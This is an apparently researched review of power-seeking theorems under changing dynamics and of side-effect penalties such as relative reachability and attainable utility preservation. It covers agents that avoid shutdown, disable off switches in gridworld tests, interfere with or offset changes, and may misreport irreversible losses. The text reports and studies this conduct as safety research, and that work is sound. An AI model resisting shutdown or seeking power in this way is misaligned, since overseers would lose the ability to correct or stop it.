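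Turner and colleagues partly anticipate this. They note that their count gives every permutation equal weight although some are more likely in practice, and that designers try to specify good reward functions, though it may be hard to find one that doesn't reward harmful power-seeking. In his thesis, Turner extends the results to decision-makers that don't choose optimally. He requires only that they be "retargetable", meaning that changing their settings can redirect them toward other outcomes, and argues that useful ways of training AI systems often have this property. He also shows that a greater share of settings leads to power-seeking when more power is at stake.

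This answers the objection that the theorems cover only perfect optimizers with arbitrary goals. But the new result is still a count of settings, with no evidence about which settings developers are likely to choose, so it doesn't give the probability that any particular system will seek power.

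## Power-seeking theorems when the dynamics change over time

A lower discount factor can't model a change in the dynamics if the agent's position still matters afterwards, and there seems to be no published theorem for this case. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists four papers with power-seeking theorems, none of which covers a transition function that changes over time. The results below on schedules, closures and redraws are therefore derived from the published proofs, with constructed examples.

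### A known schedule of change

Suppose the left room has its own corridor, so that Proposition 6.9 of Turner and colleagues applies. Let T₀, T₁ and so on be the transition tables for successive steps under some policy, which may itself depend on the date. The policy's visit distribution is then

f = e + γT₀e + γ²T₁T₀e + …

If each state's reward stays the same over time, the policy's value is still the sum, over all states, of the state's discounted visits times its reward.

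Let V_left(r) and V_right(r) be the best values the agent can get in each direction under a reward function r. Suppose some relabeling φ, which swaps places in pairs, turns every visit distribution available on the left into one available on the right. Now take any r under which left is better, and swap its rewards in the same way. Then

V_right(φr) ≥ V_left(r) > V_right(r) ≥ V_left(φr).

The first inequality holds because going right allows a relabeled copy of the best plan available on the left, and that copy is worth just as much under the relabeled rewards. The last inequality holds for the same reason, since swapping twice restores the original. Going right is therefore better under φr. Different reward functions stay different after the swap, so at least as many permutations favor going right as favor going left.

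This argument depends only on the two sets of visit distributions, not on T₀ being equal to T₁, so the result about which action is optimal extends to any known schedule for which a suitable φ exists.

Adding the date to the state restores fixed rules, so the published proposition can be applied, but the enlarged model treats "left room on Monday" and "left room on Tuesday" as separate states and shuffles their rewards separately. Most of the resulting reward functions value a room on some days and not on others. A majority among them doesn't settle what happens for goals tied to places, because those goals require the same swap at every date.

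*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) allows for such restrictions. Its theorem can count permutations within a limited set of reward functions, as long as permuting a function in the set never produces one outside it. For a finite number of dates, the theorem gives the same answer as the derivation above.

Some closures leave the symmetry intact. If two of the right-hand rooms will close for good before the agent arrives, φ can swap the left room with the right-hand room that stays open, so the two directions are optimal equally often.

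The power-seeking result can fail when rooms close on a repeating schedule. Suppose there is one room on the left and three on the right, but only one right-hand room is open at each step, and an agent on the right has to move to whichever room is open. Each side then has one open room at any step, so a relabeling of the rooms can match the two sides, but the relabeling needed changes from step to step. A very patient agent, which cares only about its long-run average reward, compares the left room's reward with the average of the three on the right. If one of the four rooms gives 0 and the others give 1, left is better in three of the four possible arrangements, with an average of 1 against 2/3. If one room gives 1 and the others give 0, right is better in three of the four, with an average of 1/3 against 0. So neither direction is at least as good for most reward functions.

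### Closures before the agent arrives

In the original maze, with uniform rewards and a very patient agent, if only k of the three right-hand rooms, chosen at random, will be open when the agent arrives, then going right is optimal with probability k/(k + 1). This is the average value of the largest of k uniform rewards.

| Right-hand rooms open on arrival | Probability that right is optimal | At least as good as left for most reward functions? |
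|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | Yes |
| 2 | 67% | Yes |
| 1 | 50% | No |

The number of doors at the start makes no difference. If the right side had thirty rooms but only two, chosen at random, would be open on arrival, going right would still be optimal with probability 67%.

With two rooms open, the agent gets the best of the three with probability 2/3 and the second best otherwise. Left can beat this only if it has the highest or second-highest reward of the four rooms, which is true in at most half of the arrangements. No single relabeling proves this, so the published condition, which is sufficient for a majority but not necessary, would not cover this case.

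With one room open, going right yields the average of the three rooms, as it does under the rota, and the 50% in the table depends on the uniform distribution. If each room independently has a 90% chance of being very good and a 10% chance of being nearly worthless, the probability that going right is optimal is about 43%. If the percentages are reversed, it is about 57%. Turner and colleagues warn that irregular randomness can make their similarity condition hard to satisfy. This is a simple example, because no relabeling can turn a guaranteed place in the left room into a one-in-three chance of each room on the right.

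Closures matter more when the rooms are farther away. Suppose each door on the right has a 5% chance of closing permanently at each step before the agent reaches it, and an agent that finds all three closed has to stay in the corridor. Going right is then optimal with probability 74% if the corridor takes one step to cross, 63% if it takes ten and 50% if it takes fifty. The probability stays at or above 50% because the corridor has its own reward, which is on average as high as the left room's.

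In these examples, only the right-hand rooms are at risk. If left also has a corridor, and every room on both sides is equally likely to be closed on arrival, an agent on the right can copy any plan available on the left by trying one room and staying in the corridor if the door is closed. The relabeling then works again, so right is at least as good for most reward functions at every discount factor. The result can fail only if the risk differs between the two sides.

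### When change redraws what every place yields

Change can also make extra choices more valuable. Suppose that, from the second step on, each step has probability h of a change that redraws every room's reward, again from a uniform distribution. The agent's preferences stay the same, but a room that had what it wants may no longer have it. The agent sees the new rewards. The first change also opens doors between the right-hand rooms, so after that change and each later one, an agent on that side can move immediately to the best of those rooms. An agent in the left room still can't leave.

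After a change, left is worth ½ per step on average and right is worth ¾. As before, let L be the left room's initial reward, C the corridor's and M the highest on the right, and let γ′ = γ(1 − h). Right is better if

(1 − γ′)C + γ′M + γh/(4(1 − γ)) > L.

Without the last term on the left-hand side, this condition is the same as the one for change as discounting. With γ = 0.99 and a hazard rate of 5%, that term is about 1.24. Since L can't exceed 1, going right is optimal for every initial reward function, even one that gives 1 in the left room and 0 everywhere else.

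| Hazard rate per step | Position stops mattering after a change | Only an agent on the right can move after a change |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.748 | 0.748 |
| 1% | 0.745 | 0.919 |
| 2% | 0.743 | 0.984 |
| 5% | 0.735 | 1 |

The entries are probabilities that right is optimal. In the last column, the probability reaches 1 at a hazard rate of about 4%.

This result depends on the agent being able to find out the new rewards. If it couldn't, going right would also be worth only ½ per step after a change, and the extra term would disappear. The result also depends on where the agent can still move after the change. If the change locked an agent on the right into its room and gave an agent on the left a choice of three, going left would be optimal for every initial reward function at the same hazard rate, even though the right has more rooms at the start.

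### Retargetable agents

Turner and Tadepalli's theorem applies to any procedure that takes a setting, such as a reward function, and chooses between two sets of outcomes, A and B. Its statement doesn't involve an environment. Suppose n relabelings each turn every setting that favors A into one that favors B, and no two of the resulting settings are the same. Then at least n times as many settings favor B as favor A.

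The video game *Pac-Man* illustrates the theorem. In one direction a ghost kills the player, and in the other the player can reach a cherry or an apple. If the three outcomes have utilities of 10, 5 and 0 in some order, a fruit is best in four of the six orders. An agent that sought the lowest utility would also head for a fruit in four of the six. The theorem covers many other imperfect agents too, including some that choose partly at random, as long as their choices depend only on the expected utilities of the outcomes.

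The theorem is general enough to remain true when the rules change, but one has to check its condition again for the new outcomes. In the maze with known closures, a very patient agent has as many suitable relabelings as right-hand rooms open on arrival. The agent has no suitable relabelings if one random room will be open.

An agent's tendency to keep options open also depends on what it has learned about the environment's rules, which may be out of date. Turner and Tadepalli discuss *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game that is hard to explore. DQN, an early deep-learning program for such games, never gets out of the first room, so no choice of reward can redirect it to another room. They expect better learning methods to be easier to redirect. By the same reasoning, an agent that hasn't discovered a newly opened door can't be redirected through it, and one that doesn't know that doors have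 closed may go right as often as before.

Turner and Tadepalli say they don't see how to apply their theorem to partially observable processes with infinitely many states. This is a serious gap for changing environments, because an agent that must infer from experience how its environment changes can have infinitely many beliefs about it.

### Agents that learned their goal in training

The theorems so far count all permutations of a reward function, but training rules many of them out. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, count only the goals that fit an agent's behavior in training. In their example, the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level during training, so the agent's behavior fit both "reach the coin" and "reach the end".

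The agent then enters a new situation, where it can either shut down or carry on. Swapping rewards among states that the agent never visited in training doesn't affect whether a goal fits its training. In the model, the shutdown state gives its reward once, whereas the agent can collect the reward of some other states repeatedly. If a goal makes shutdown best, swapping the shutdown reward with the reward of one of those states makes carrying on better. With n such states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the agent's training lead it to avoid shutdown, or 90% if there are nine.

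The published proof uses states that the agent can keep revisiting with certainty, and a changing environment may have none. But because rewards in this model are never negative, the swap requires only that the agent can expect more than one discounted visit to the state. This condition can hold or fail whether or not the dynamics change.

For example, suppose a state is d steps away, the agent can stay there once it arrives, and the state has a 5% chance per step of disappearing for good, starting after the first step. With γ = 0.99, the expected number of discounted visits is

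0.9405^(d−1) / (1 − 0.9405).

This is more than one for states up to 46 steps away, compared with 459 steps without the danger. The danger reduces the number of states that count, but if 19 remain within 46 steps, at least 95% of the compatible goals still favor carrying on.

This makes Krakovna and Kramar's result more robust than the original theorems in one respect, though partly because of how they model shutdown. If the shutdown state gave its reward at every step, as the left room does, expecting more than one visit elsewhere would not be enough. They also assume that the agent's goal is drawn at random from the compatible set, and that the agent can't return from the new situation to any place it visited in training. A change in the rules could reopen such a route. Swapping rewards might then alter what the agent would have done in training, in which case the proof would no longer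 apply.

### Resources that may stop being useful

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the world into regions, each with its own fixed transition function. An agent uses resources to act, and its actions may use up resources or produce new ones. Extra resources are never harmful, because they can only add to the available actions and the agent can always leave them unused.

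"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" calls a plan a "cheap lunch" if it uses some resources but causes no permanent loss of them. For example, solar panels take energy to make but later return it. The paper shows that if an agent is indifferent to what happens in a region and has been producing nothing there, it can add a compatible cheap lunch in that region without ending up worse off. An agent may therefore have a reason to exploit a region it doesn't care about.

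The argument replaces one plan with another, and it still works if the transition functions change on a known schedule. The new plan must gain back at least the resources it uses, under the rules that will apply at each date. Resources must also keep their value while the agent isn't using them, as they do in the original model. Money doesn't meet this requirement during hyperinflation, because it loses value while the agent holds it.

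When change is random, a plan may produce more than it uses on average, but not every time. Suppose a solar panel takes 10 units of energy to build and makes 1 unit per step, but has a 5% chance of failing permanently before each step. It produces 19 units on average, but has only about a 60% chance of lasting long enough to replace the energy used to build it. If the chance of failure is 10%, it produces only 9 units on average and isn't worth building for its energy. Extra resources still do no harm once the agent has them, unless they attract a thief, but acquiring them may no longer be worthwhile.

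Tarsney quotes a related objection by the philosopher Gallow (2024), who accepts that some goals are useful to most agents but doesn't think power is one of them. Gallow points out that if "power" means being able to pursue one's ends without giving anything up, it is useful by definition, and the claim that it is useful becomes uninteresting. The condition that nothing is given up matters especially when the rules change. An ability that requires no sacrifice does no harm even if it expires tomorrow, but the commuter can lose money by insuring a car that the city is about to ban.

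### Decision trees without fixed dynamics

Tarsney doesn't need fixed dynamics because he describes choices with a finite decision tree. Either the agent or chance picks each branch until the agent reaches a final outcome. Each moment is a separate point in the tree with its own branches and probabilities, so no general rule has to hold from one step to the next. If a railway closes on March 1, the points after that date have no branch for the train.

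An agent's options at any point are the probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about, which Tarsney calls lotteries. He then considers an agent with random goals, assuming that every way of swapping utilities among the outcomes is equally likely, that no utility function is ruled out in advance, and that the agent almost certainly cares about something.

If one branch offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, this random agent is more likely to choose the branch with more lotteries. If the larger set also extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose the larger set. Like Turner and colleagues, Tarsney also allows relabeling the outcomes before comparing the two sets. If one branch contains a relabeled copy of the other's lotteries, the agent is at least as likely to choose it as the other, though not always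 more likely.

These results apply to the maze when the schedule of closures is known. As long as one right-hand room will be open on arrival, the options from going right include a relabeled copy of those from going left. But if only one right-hand room will be open and chance decides which, going right gives a one-in-three chance of each room, while going left gives one room for certain. Neither set of options then contains a copy of the other, so Tarsney's comparisons don't rank them.

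He proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one the random agent is more likely to choose. One version of his example has four possible outcomes. One branch lets the agent rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The other branch lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to ½, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest.

| The agent's utilities | Rule out one outcome | Favor one outcome |
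|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome worth 1, three worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easily satisfied agent wants protection from the worst outcome, while a hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the best one. Which branch offers more power therefore depends on the kinds of goals agents tend to have. The same problem arose with the rota in the maze.

Changing dynamics probably make it more common that neither of two choices offers every lottery the other does. Tarsney notes that free information never removes a lottery from the agent's options. But if a route may close while the agent waits for information, waiting does remove one, because the agent can no longer be certain of taking that route. Neither waiting nor acting now then offers everything the other does.

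Survival is a clearer case because a destroyed agent has only one lottery over outcomes left, and a surviving agent could usually get the same one by doing nothing. This holds however the rules change, as long as doing nothing has the same effects as being destroyed, which may not be true if opponents react to the agent's presence.

The ranking problem also matters less when an agent might gain near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. An agent with almost any goal would find such power attractive, unless its prospects were already very good or it had to sacrifice a great deal to gain the power. Tarsney thinks the theory may predict relatively little where power is spread among many agents and seeking it is risky, as in the present human world.

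## Measuring an agent's side effects while the environment changes by itself

The power-seeking theorems describe agents that keep options open for their own purposes. Designers may also want an agent to keep options open for people. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a robot that has to carry a box across a room. If its reward depends only on the box, it may break a vase in its way.

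No designer can list everything that a robot shouldn't damage. One alternative is to subtract a penalty from the robot's reward whenever it makes states harder to reach or goals harder to achieve. If the robot breaks a vase, it can no longer reach any state in which that vase is intact, so it is penalized even if the designer never thought of vases. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) argues for avoiding unplanned changes in general, because people's surroundings already suit them fairly well and a random change is more likely to do harm than good. But those surroundings also change without the robot, so the designer has to separate the robot's effects from other changes when calculating the penalty.

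### Relative reachability and the choice of baseline

Krakovna and colleagues compare the agent's present state s with a baseline state b, which represents the world without side effects. They measure how easily an agent can get from state x to state y by

R(x; y) = max over policies of E[γᴺ],

where N is the number of steps the journey takes. If γ = 1, this is the highest possible probability of ever getting there. The relative reachability penalty is the average loss of reachability over all states y:

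d(s; b) = average over y of max{R(b; y) − R(s; y), 0}.

At each step the agent receives its ordinary reward minus w × d, where the designer chooses the weight w. An older method penalized the agent only for losing the ability to return to one particular state, so it penalized breaking a hundred vases no more than breaking one. Averaging over all states penalizes larger losses more. With a suitable weight, the agent will still do necessary damage, such as breaking eggs to make an omelette, if the reward is large enough.

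In a constructed example, a robot can reach ten rooms, and builders are about to wall up three of them. While they work, the robot permanently jams the door of a fourth room. For simplicity, each room counts as one state and γ = 1.

The most obvious baseline is the starting state. The robot could reach ten rooms then and can reach six now, so the penalty is 0.4, even though the builders caused most of the loss. If the robot also stops the builders, it can reach nine rooms and the penalty falls to 0.1. This baseline therefore rewards the robot for preventing changes it didn't cause, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

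A second baseline is the state that would exist if the robot had done nothing since the start. Seven rooms would be open in that state, so jamming the door adds a penalty of 0.1 whether or not the robot stops the builders. The robot receives this penalty again at every step for as long as the door stays jammed.

The third baseline, stepwise inaction, is the state that would have resulted if the robot had done nothing in the latest step only. The robot receives a penalty of 0.1 when it jams the door and none afterwards, because the jammed door is then part of the baseline.

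### Attainable utility preservation

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, measure what the agent could achieve instead of where it could go. The designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions. Q_i(s, a) is the most the agent can expect to earn under the i-th of these if it takes action a in state s and then pursues that reward alone. With ∅ for doing nothing, the penalty is

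penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|,

and the agent maximizes

R(s, a) − w × penalty(s, a) / Σ Q_i(s, ∅).

Suppose there are two auxiliary rewards, and a robot that does nothing could earn 8 on the first and 2 on the second. After moving a shelf, it could earn 6 and 3. The penalty is 2 + 1 = 3, which is 30% of the do-nothing total of 10. With w = 0.67, moving the shelf reduces the robot's reward by about 0.2.

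Like POWER, this penalty is based on optimal values. The auxiliary rewards needn't resemble what the designer really wants. Turner and colleagues drew them at random and found that five were enough to prevent side effects in a small test. They infer that the ability to achieve one goal usually goes together with the ability to achieve others.

In his thesis, Turner also describes the problem as a game in which a person tells the agent its true goal only after it has begun to act. Until then, the agent should do well on average over the plausible goals. The planner in the valley faced a similar problem, where the prospect of learning was a reason not to build yet.

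### Sushi, a vase and a box

Krakovna and colleagues tested the baselines in gridworlds, small simulated worlds made of squares. In the first, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi toward a hungry person while the agent walks to a goal. Taking the dish off the belt doesn't change how quickly the agent can reach the goal. In the second, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. In the third, a box blocks the way to the goal. The shortest path pushes the box into a corner, where it stays forever, but a slightly longer path keeps it movable.

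The agents learned by trial and error over 10,000 attempts. The table shows what they did with the relative reachability penalty and a γ of 0.99.

| Test | Starting state | Inaction from the start | Stepwise inaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sushi | Takes the dish | Leaves the dish | Leaves the dish |
| Vase | Rescues the vase | Rescues the vase, then puts it back | Rescues the vase |
| Box | Keeps the box movable | Keeps the box movable | Keeps the box movable |

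If the baseline is the starting state, the agent takes the sushi to stop it from being eaten, because eating it is irreversible. If the baseline is inaction from the start, the agent undoes its own useful work, which researchers call offsetting. For example, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase that would otherwise have broken is penalized at every step while the vase stays intact. Once it has collected its reward, it does better to let the vase break. This problem disappears with γ = 1 and a penalty only on losses. The rescue then incurs no penalty because the agent can still put the vase back, so it has lost no options.

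Turner and colleagues ran five similar tests. Attainable utility preservation passed all of them when it used the stepwise baseline and looked several steps ahead. With the starting state as the baseline, the agent stopped a pallet that was moving toward a person, even though its task didn't require this. With inaction from the start as the baseline, it rescued the vase and then put it back on the belt.

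These results clearly show how each baseline fails, but they are weak evidence that any of them would work in a larger world. The planning agents had perfect models of their environments. Krakovna and colleagues also chose the weight w using a score that measured the behavior they wanted, and a designer outside the laboratory wouldn't have that score. Turner later extended his method to more complex worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where patterns change by themselves, and reports that the agent still completed its tasks.

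### Effects that come late

When an agent drops a vase from a tall building, the vase breaks several seconds later. By then the vase is already falling in the stepwise baseline too, so the agent gets no penalty when it breaks. The usual remedy is to simulate two futures at each step, one after the agent's action and one after doing nothing, with the agent idle from then on in both. The penalty then depends on how the two futures differ.

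The difference can be large. Turner and colleagues describe an agent that will shut down unless it disables its off switch within two steps. Suppose an auxiliary reward gives 1 for each step the agent stays on. With γ = 0.996, disabling the switch at the first step is worth 250 and doing nothing is worth 249, because the agent could still disable it at the next step, so the penalty for disabling it is 1. If the baseline is instead a simulation where the agent stays idle, the agent shuts down in that simulation and the penalty is close to 250.

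Even with this remedy, the stepwise baseline can discourage an agent from cleaning up after itself. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) imagine an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The simulation includes the wind, so the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. From then on, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so closing the door doesn't reduce the agent's penalty.

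They therefore prefer a baseline of inaction from the start, and would prevent harmful offsetting by rewarding the agent for every state in which its task is complete. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, object that many tasks have no clear end and that such a reward gives the agent a reason to avoid being switched off afterwards. They suggest letting the agent undo what it did along the way, such as opening the door, but not what follows from completing the task, such as the vase being safe. Telling these apart requires a causal model of the environment, and they leave tasks without a distinct goal as an open problem.

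### Outdated maps and wrong forecasts

The agents in the 2018 experiments used the moves they had made to learn which states they could reach. Their method records a shorter route whenever the agent finds one but never removes a route that has closed, so it works only if the environment's rules stay fixed.

Suppose stairs and an elevator both lead to three of the robot's ten rooms, and the elevator has permanently broken down since the robot last used it. If the robot blocks the stairs, it cuts off three rooms, but its map still shows the elevator as working, so its penalty is 0 instead of 0.3. If the elevator has a 2% chance of failing each day and the robot last used it 30 days ago, the probability that the elevator still works is 0.55. The average loss from blocking the stairs is therefore about 0.14.

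Forgetting old experience, as a gambler does with a sliding window, can create the opposite problem. If the robot deletes every route it hasn't used lately, it treats distant rooms as already closed, so it can cut them off without penalty. Run and Ding recommend testing learning programs with deliberately outdated evidence to see how badly it misleads them, and the same test would be useful for these penalties.

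Using inaction from the start as the baseline also requires a forecast of a world that nobody can observe, covering the whole time since the agent began. Suppose the robot expects the builders to wall up three rooms, but they speed up and wall up five. A robot that has done nothing receives a penalty of 0.2 for the two extra rooms, which it could have avoided by stopping the builders. A wrong forecast can thus give the robot a reason to interfere, which this baseline was supposed to prevent. If the builders wall up only one room, the robot can close the other two without penalty.

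The stepwise baseline is less vulnerable, because the penalty for doing nothing is always zero. The same model predicts what happens if the agent acts and if it does nothing, so some of the model's errors cancel out. But Lindner and colleagues point out that in a chaotic environment, such as one with weather, almost any action eventually makes a large difference. The agent then gets a large penalty for almost everything it does. If the designer lowers the penalty's weight enough for the agent to act, the agent may also cause real harm.

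Doing nothing can also be dangerous. In an example from the 2018 paper, an agent driving along a winding road will crash if it lets go of the wheel. Measured against a crash, spilling coffee in the car carries no penalty. Handing control to a person might be a better baseline. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) describes a related proposal by Kosoy (2021), which judges performance against an agent that always delegates to a human.

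### Options that would disappear anyway

If the builders will soon wall up a room, how much should the robot pay for closing it first? In the stepwise method of Krakovna and colleagues, the penalty is a weighted average over the simulated future, with a weight of (1 − γ)γᵏ on the situation k steps ahead. If the room would otherwise stay open for n more steps, closing it now costs

0.1 × (1 − γⁿ).

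The table uses γ = 0.99 and ignores the time it takes to walk to the room.

| When the room would close without the robot | Penalty for closing it now |
|---|---|
| In 5 steps | 0.005 |
| In 100 steps | 0.063 |
| At a random time, with a hazard rate of 5% per step | 0.017 |
| Never | 0.100 |

The penalty shrinks because an option that will soon disappear is usually worth less, like a mining right that the government may cancel. This is reasonable for a storeroom nobody needs this week, but much less so for the last ferry off an island, which is valuable because there won't be another. An agent that blocks the ferry an hour before the service ends receives almost no penalty, although it may strand everyone who was waiting.

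When the baseline is the starting state, the robot receives the full penalty for every closure. The penalties for closures it can't prevent are the same whatever it does, so they don't affect its choices. The harm comes from closures it could prevent but shouldn't, because the penalty gives it a reason to prevent them.

### Should gains count as side effects?

Relative reachability counts only losses, whereas attainable utility preservation counts any change. The next table compares the two for the ten rooms.

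| What the robot does | Starting state, losses only | Inaction from the start, losses only | Inaction from the start, any change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Jams one door | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Stops the builders | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Jams one door and stops the builders | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |

Only the last column discourages the robot from stopping the builders. Turner and colleagues count gains for a similar reason. Avoiding shutdown counts as a gain, so a penalty on losses alone wouldn't discourage an agent from disabling its off switch. In their tests, the agent disabled the switch when it was penalized only for losses, but not when it was penalized for any change. The 2018 paper reports the same difference with a baseline of inaction from the start. With the starting-state baseline, agents left the switch alone in the 2018 tests but disabled it in those of Turner and colleagues.

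A penalty that counts every change also discourages improvements, which is a serious drawback, particularly when the environment is getting worse by itself. A robot that clears a landslide from the only road out of a village would be penalized for each of the many options it restores. Lindner and colleagues mention a factory controller that finds a free way to remove carbon dioxide from the air, which the penalty would discourage it from using. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) uses the stepwise baseline but penalizes only changes for the worse. The agent then needs some way to judge which changes are worse, and the penalty was partly meant to avoid the need for such judgments.

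*An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) objects that attainable utility preservation and the method based on future tasks measure only the agent's own options. A robot that can climb through windows loses little when it locks a door, but the people inside may lose a great deal.

### Rewarding the ability to do later tasks

The 2020 paper by Krakovna and colleagues replaces the penalty with a reward for being able to carry out a later task, such as putting flowers in the vase. To avoid interference, it compares the agent with an imaginary one that has done nothing since the start. If the real agent needs N steps to complete the later task and the idle one needs N′, the reward is proportional to

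γ^max(N, N′).

If the idle agent needs three steps and the real agent needs five, the reward is γ⁵. If the real agent needs only one step, the reward is γ³, so it gains nothing from being better placed than the idle agent. A task that would have become impossible even with an idle agent gives zero reward whatever the real agent does, so the agent has no reason to save the sushi.

Krakovna and colleagues say an agent has an incentive to interfere if, with no task, it could earn more of this extra reward by acting than by doing nothing. They prove that this incentive doesn't exist in a deterministic environment. The proof relies on max(N, N′) never being smaller than N′, which is true whether or not the rules change. The result should therefore extend to changes on a known schedule, as long as the later tasks depend on place rather than date and arriving once is enough to complete them.

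In their most complex gridworlds, the agent collects coins among boxes that it can push into irreversible positions. With two boxes, an agent without the extra reward caused two side effects per attempt, an agent with the exact version of the reward caused none, and an agent with a version estimated by a neural network caused 0.53. With three boxes, the exact version ran out of memory, and the estimated version reduced side effects from 3 to 1.04. In the sushi test, the agent with the estimated version interfered 0.64 times per attempt, and adding the idle agent reduced this to 0.05.

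### One course of events or the odds?

The proof doesn't cover chance events. In an example from the 2020 paper, a person walks into a room and knocks over a vase 10% of the time. The agent shouldn't stop the person from breaking the vase, and shouldn't break it itself when the person leaves it intact. If the baseline averages over all cases, an intact vase is reachable with probability 0.9. Whenever the person breaks the vase, an idle agent is penalized for the drop from 0.9 to 0, which it could avoid by stopping the person.

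Krakovna and colleagues would rather compare the outcome with what would otherwise have happened on that occasion, given the same chance events, but they don't know how to do this outside a simulator. Lindner and colleagues consider a single course of events an unreliable standard in a chaotic environment, so they would compare the probability of each outcome with and without the agent's actions, averaging over disturbances that the agent didn't cause.

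Averaging on both sides avoids the problem with the vase. An idle agent leaves the chance of breakage at 10% and receives no penalty, while an agent that stops the person lowers it to zero. But an agent that always stopped the person and then broke the vase itself one time in ten would also leave the chance at 10%. Comparing probabilities therefore can't fully replace knowing whether the agent or the person caused the breakage.

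*Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) defines side effects for insurance purposes. An action has a side effect if it changes the probabilities of outcomes in certain outside systems, such as bank ledgers, and the agent can't undo the change within agreed limits on time and cost. A contract specifies in advance what counts as doing nothing, so the operator can't later choose a baseline that makes the agent look harmless.

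*Look Back* (2026) may help with comparing single occasions, although it doesn't aim to measure side effects. It trains agents using models that predict what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. When these predictions were exact, learning stayed stable as the environment became more random, while two standard methods quickly got worse.

*Counterfactual World Models* (2026) examines when a model can accurately predict what would have happened if an agent had done nothing. Suppose a model expects a robot to roll 4 meters, but it rolls 5. If wind added the extra meter, an idle robot would also have moved 1 meter. If a slippery floor made every movement 25% longer, an idle robot would have stayed where it was. The simplest method predicts that the idle robot moves 1 meter in both cases, so it is correct only for the wind. For one kind of additive disturbance, the paper finds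 that this method's squared error is at most 3.3% of what it would be if the prediction ignored the actual outcome. The error grows as disturbances become more like the slippery floor.

### Agents that use software tools

Researchers now apply these ideas to language-model agents, which can send messages, move money and delete files. According to *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026), researchers have mostly studied side effects when evaluating such agents rather than when training them. *POLAR* (2026) describes a move from classifying actions as reversible or irreversible to grading how reversible they are, and gives each of an agent's actions a reversibility score.

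*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by whether they change nothing, can be exactly reversed, can only be compensated for at some loss, or can't be put right at all. If a user changes the instructions halfway through a job, the loss from adapting depends on which actions the agent has already taken. Better tools can reduce that loss, for example by postponing irreversible steps, but a better language model can't. An action's class may also change with time. For example, a customer may be able to cancel a payment in the morning but have to ask for a refund in the afternoon.

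The right amount of caution can change too. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of useful weights may be so narrow that lowering w step by step takes the agent straight from doing nothing to doing harm. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the weight automatically, raising it after harmful outcomes and lowering it after harmless ones. They prove that the long-run rate of harm stays within a chosen target even if the environment changes, provided that enough caution eventually prevents harm. That condition fails for the car on the winding road if the cautious choice is to do nothing. Limiting the average rate also offers little protection against a single irreversible disaster.

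Small risks can add up when several agents work for the same person. In *The Irreversibility Budget*, Mohammadi (2026) proposes keeping a running total of the irreversible losses a group of agents could cause, and blocking any action that would push the total over a limit. In a controlled study, checking each action separately allowed groups to exceed their limit by a factor of up to 48, while the running total kept every group within its limit when losses were estimated correctly. Mohammadi considers estimating the losses the main unsolved problem, because they can be correlated and agents may misreport them.
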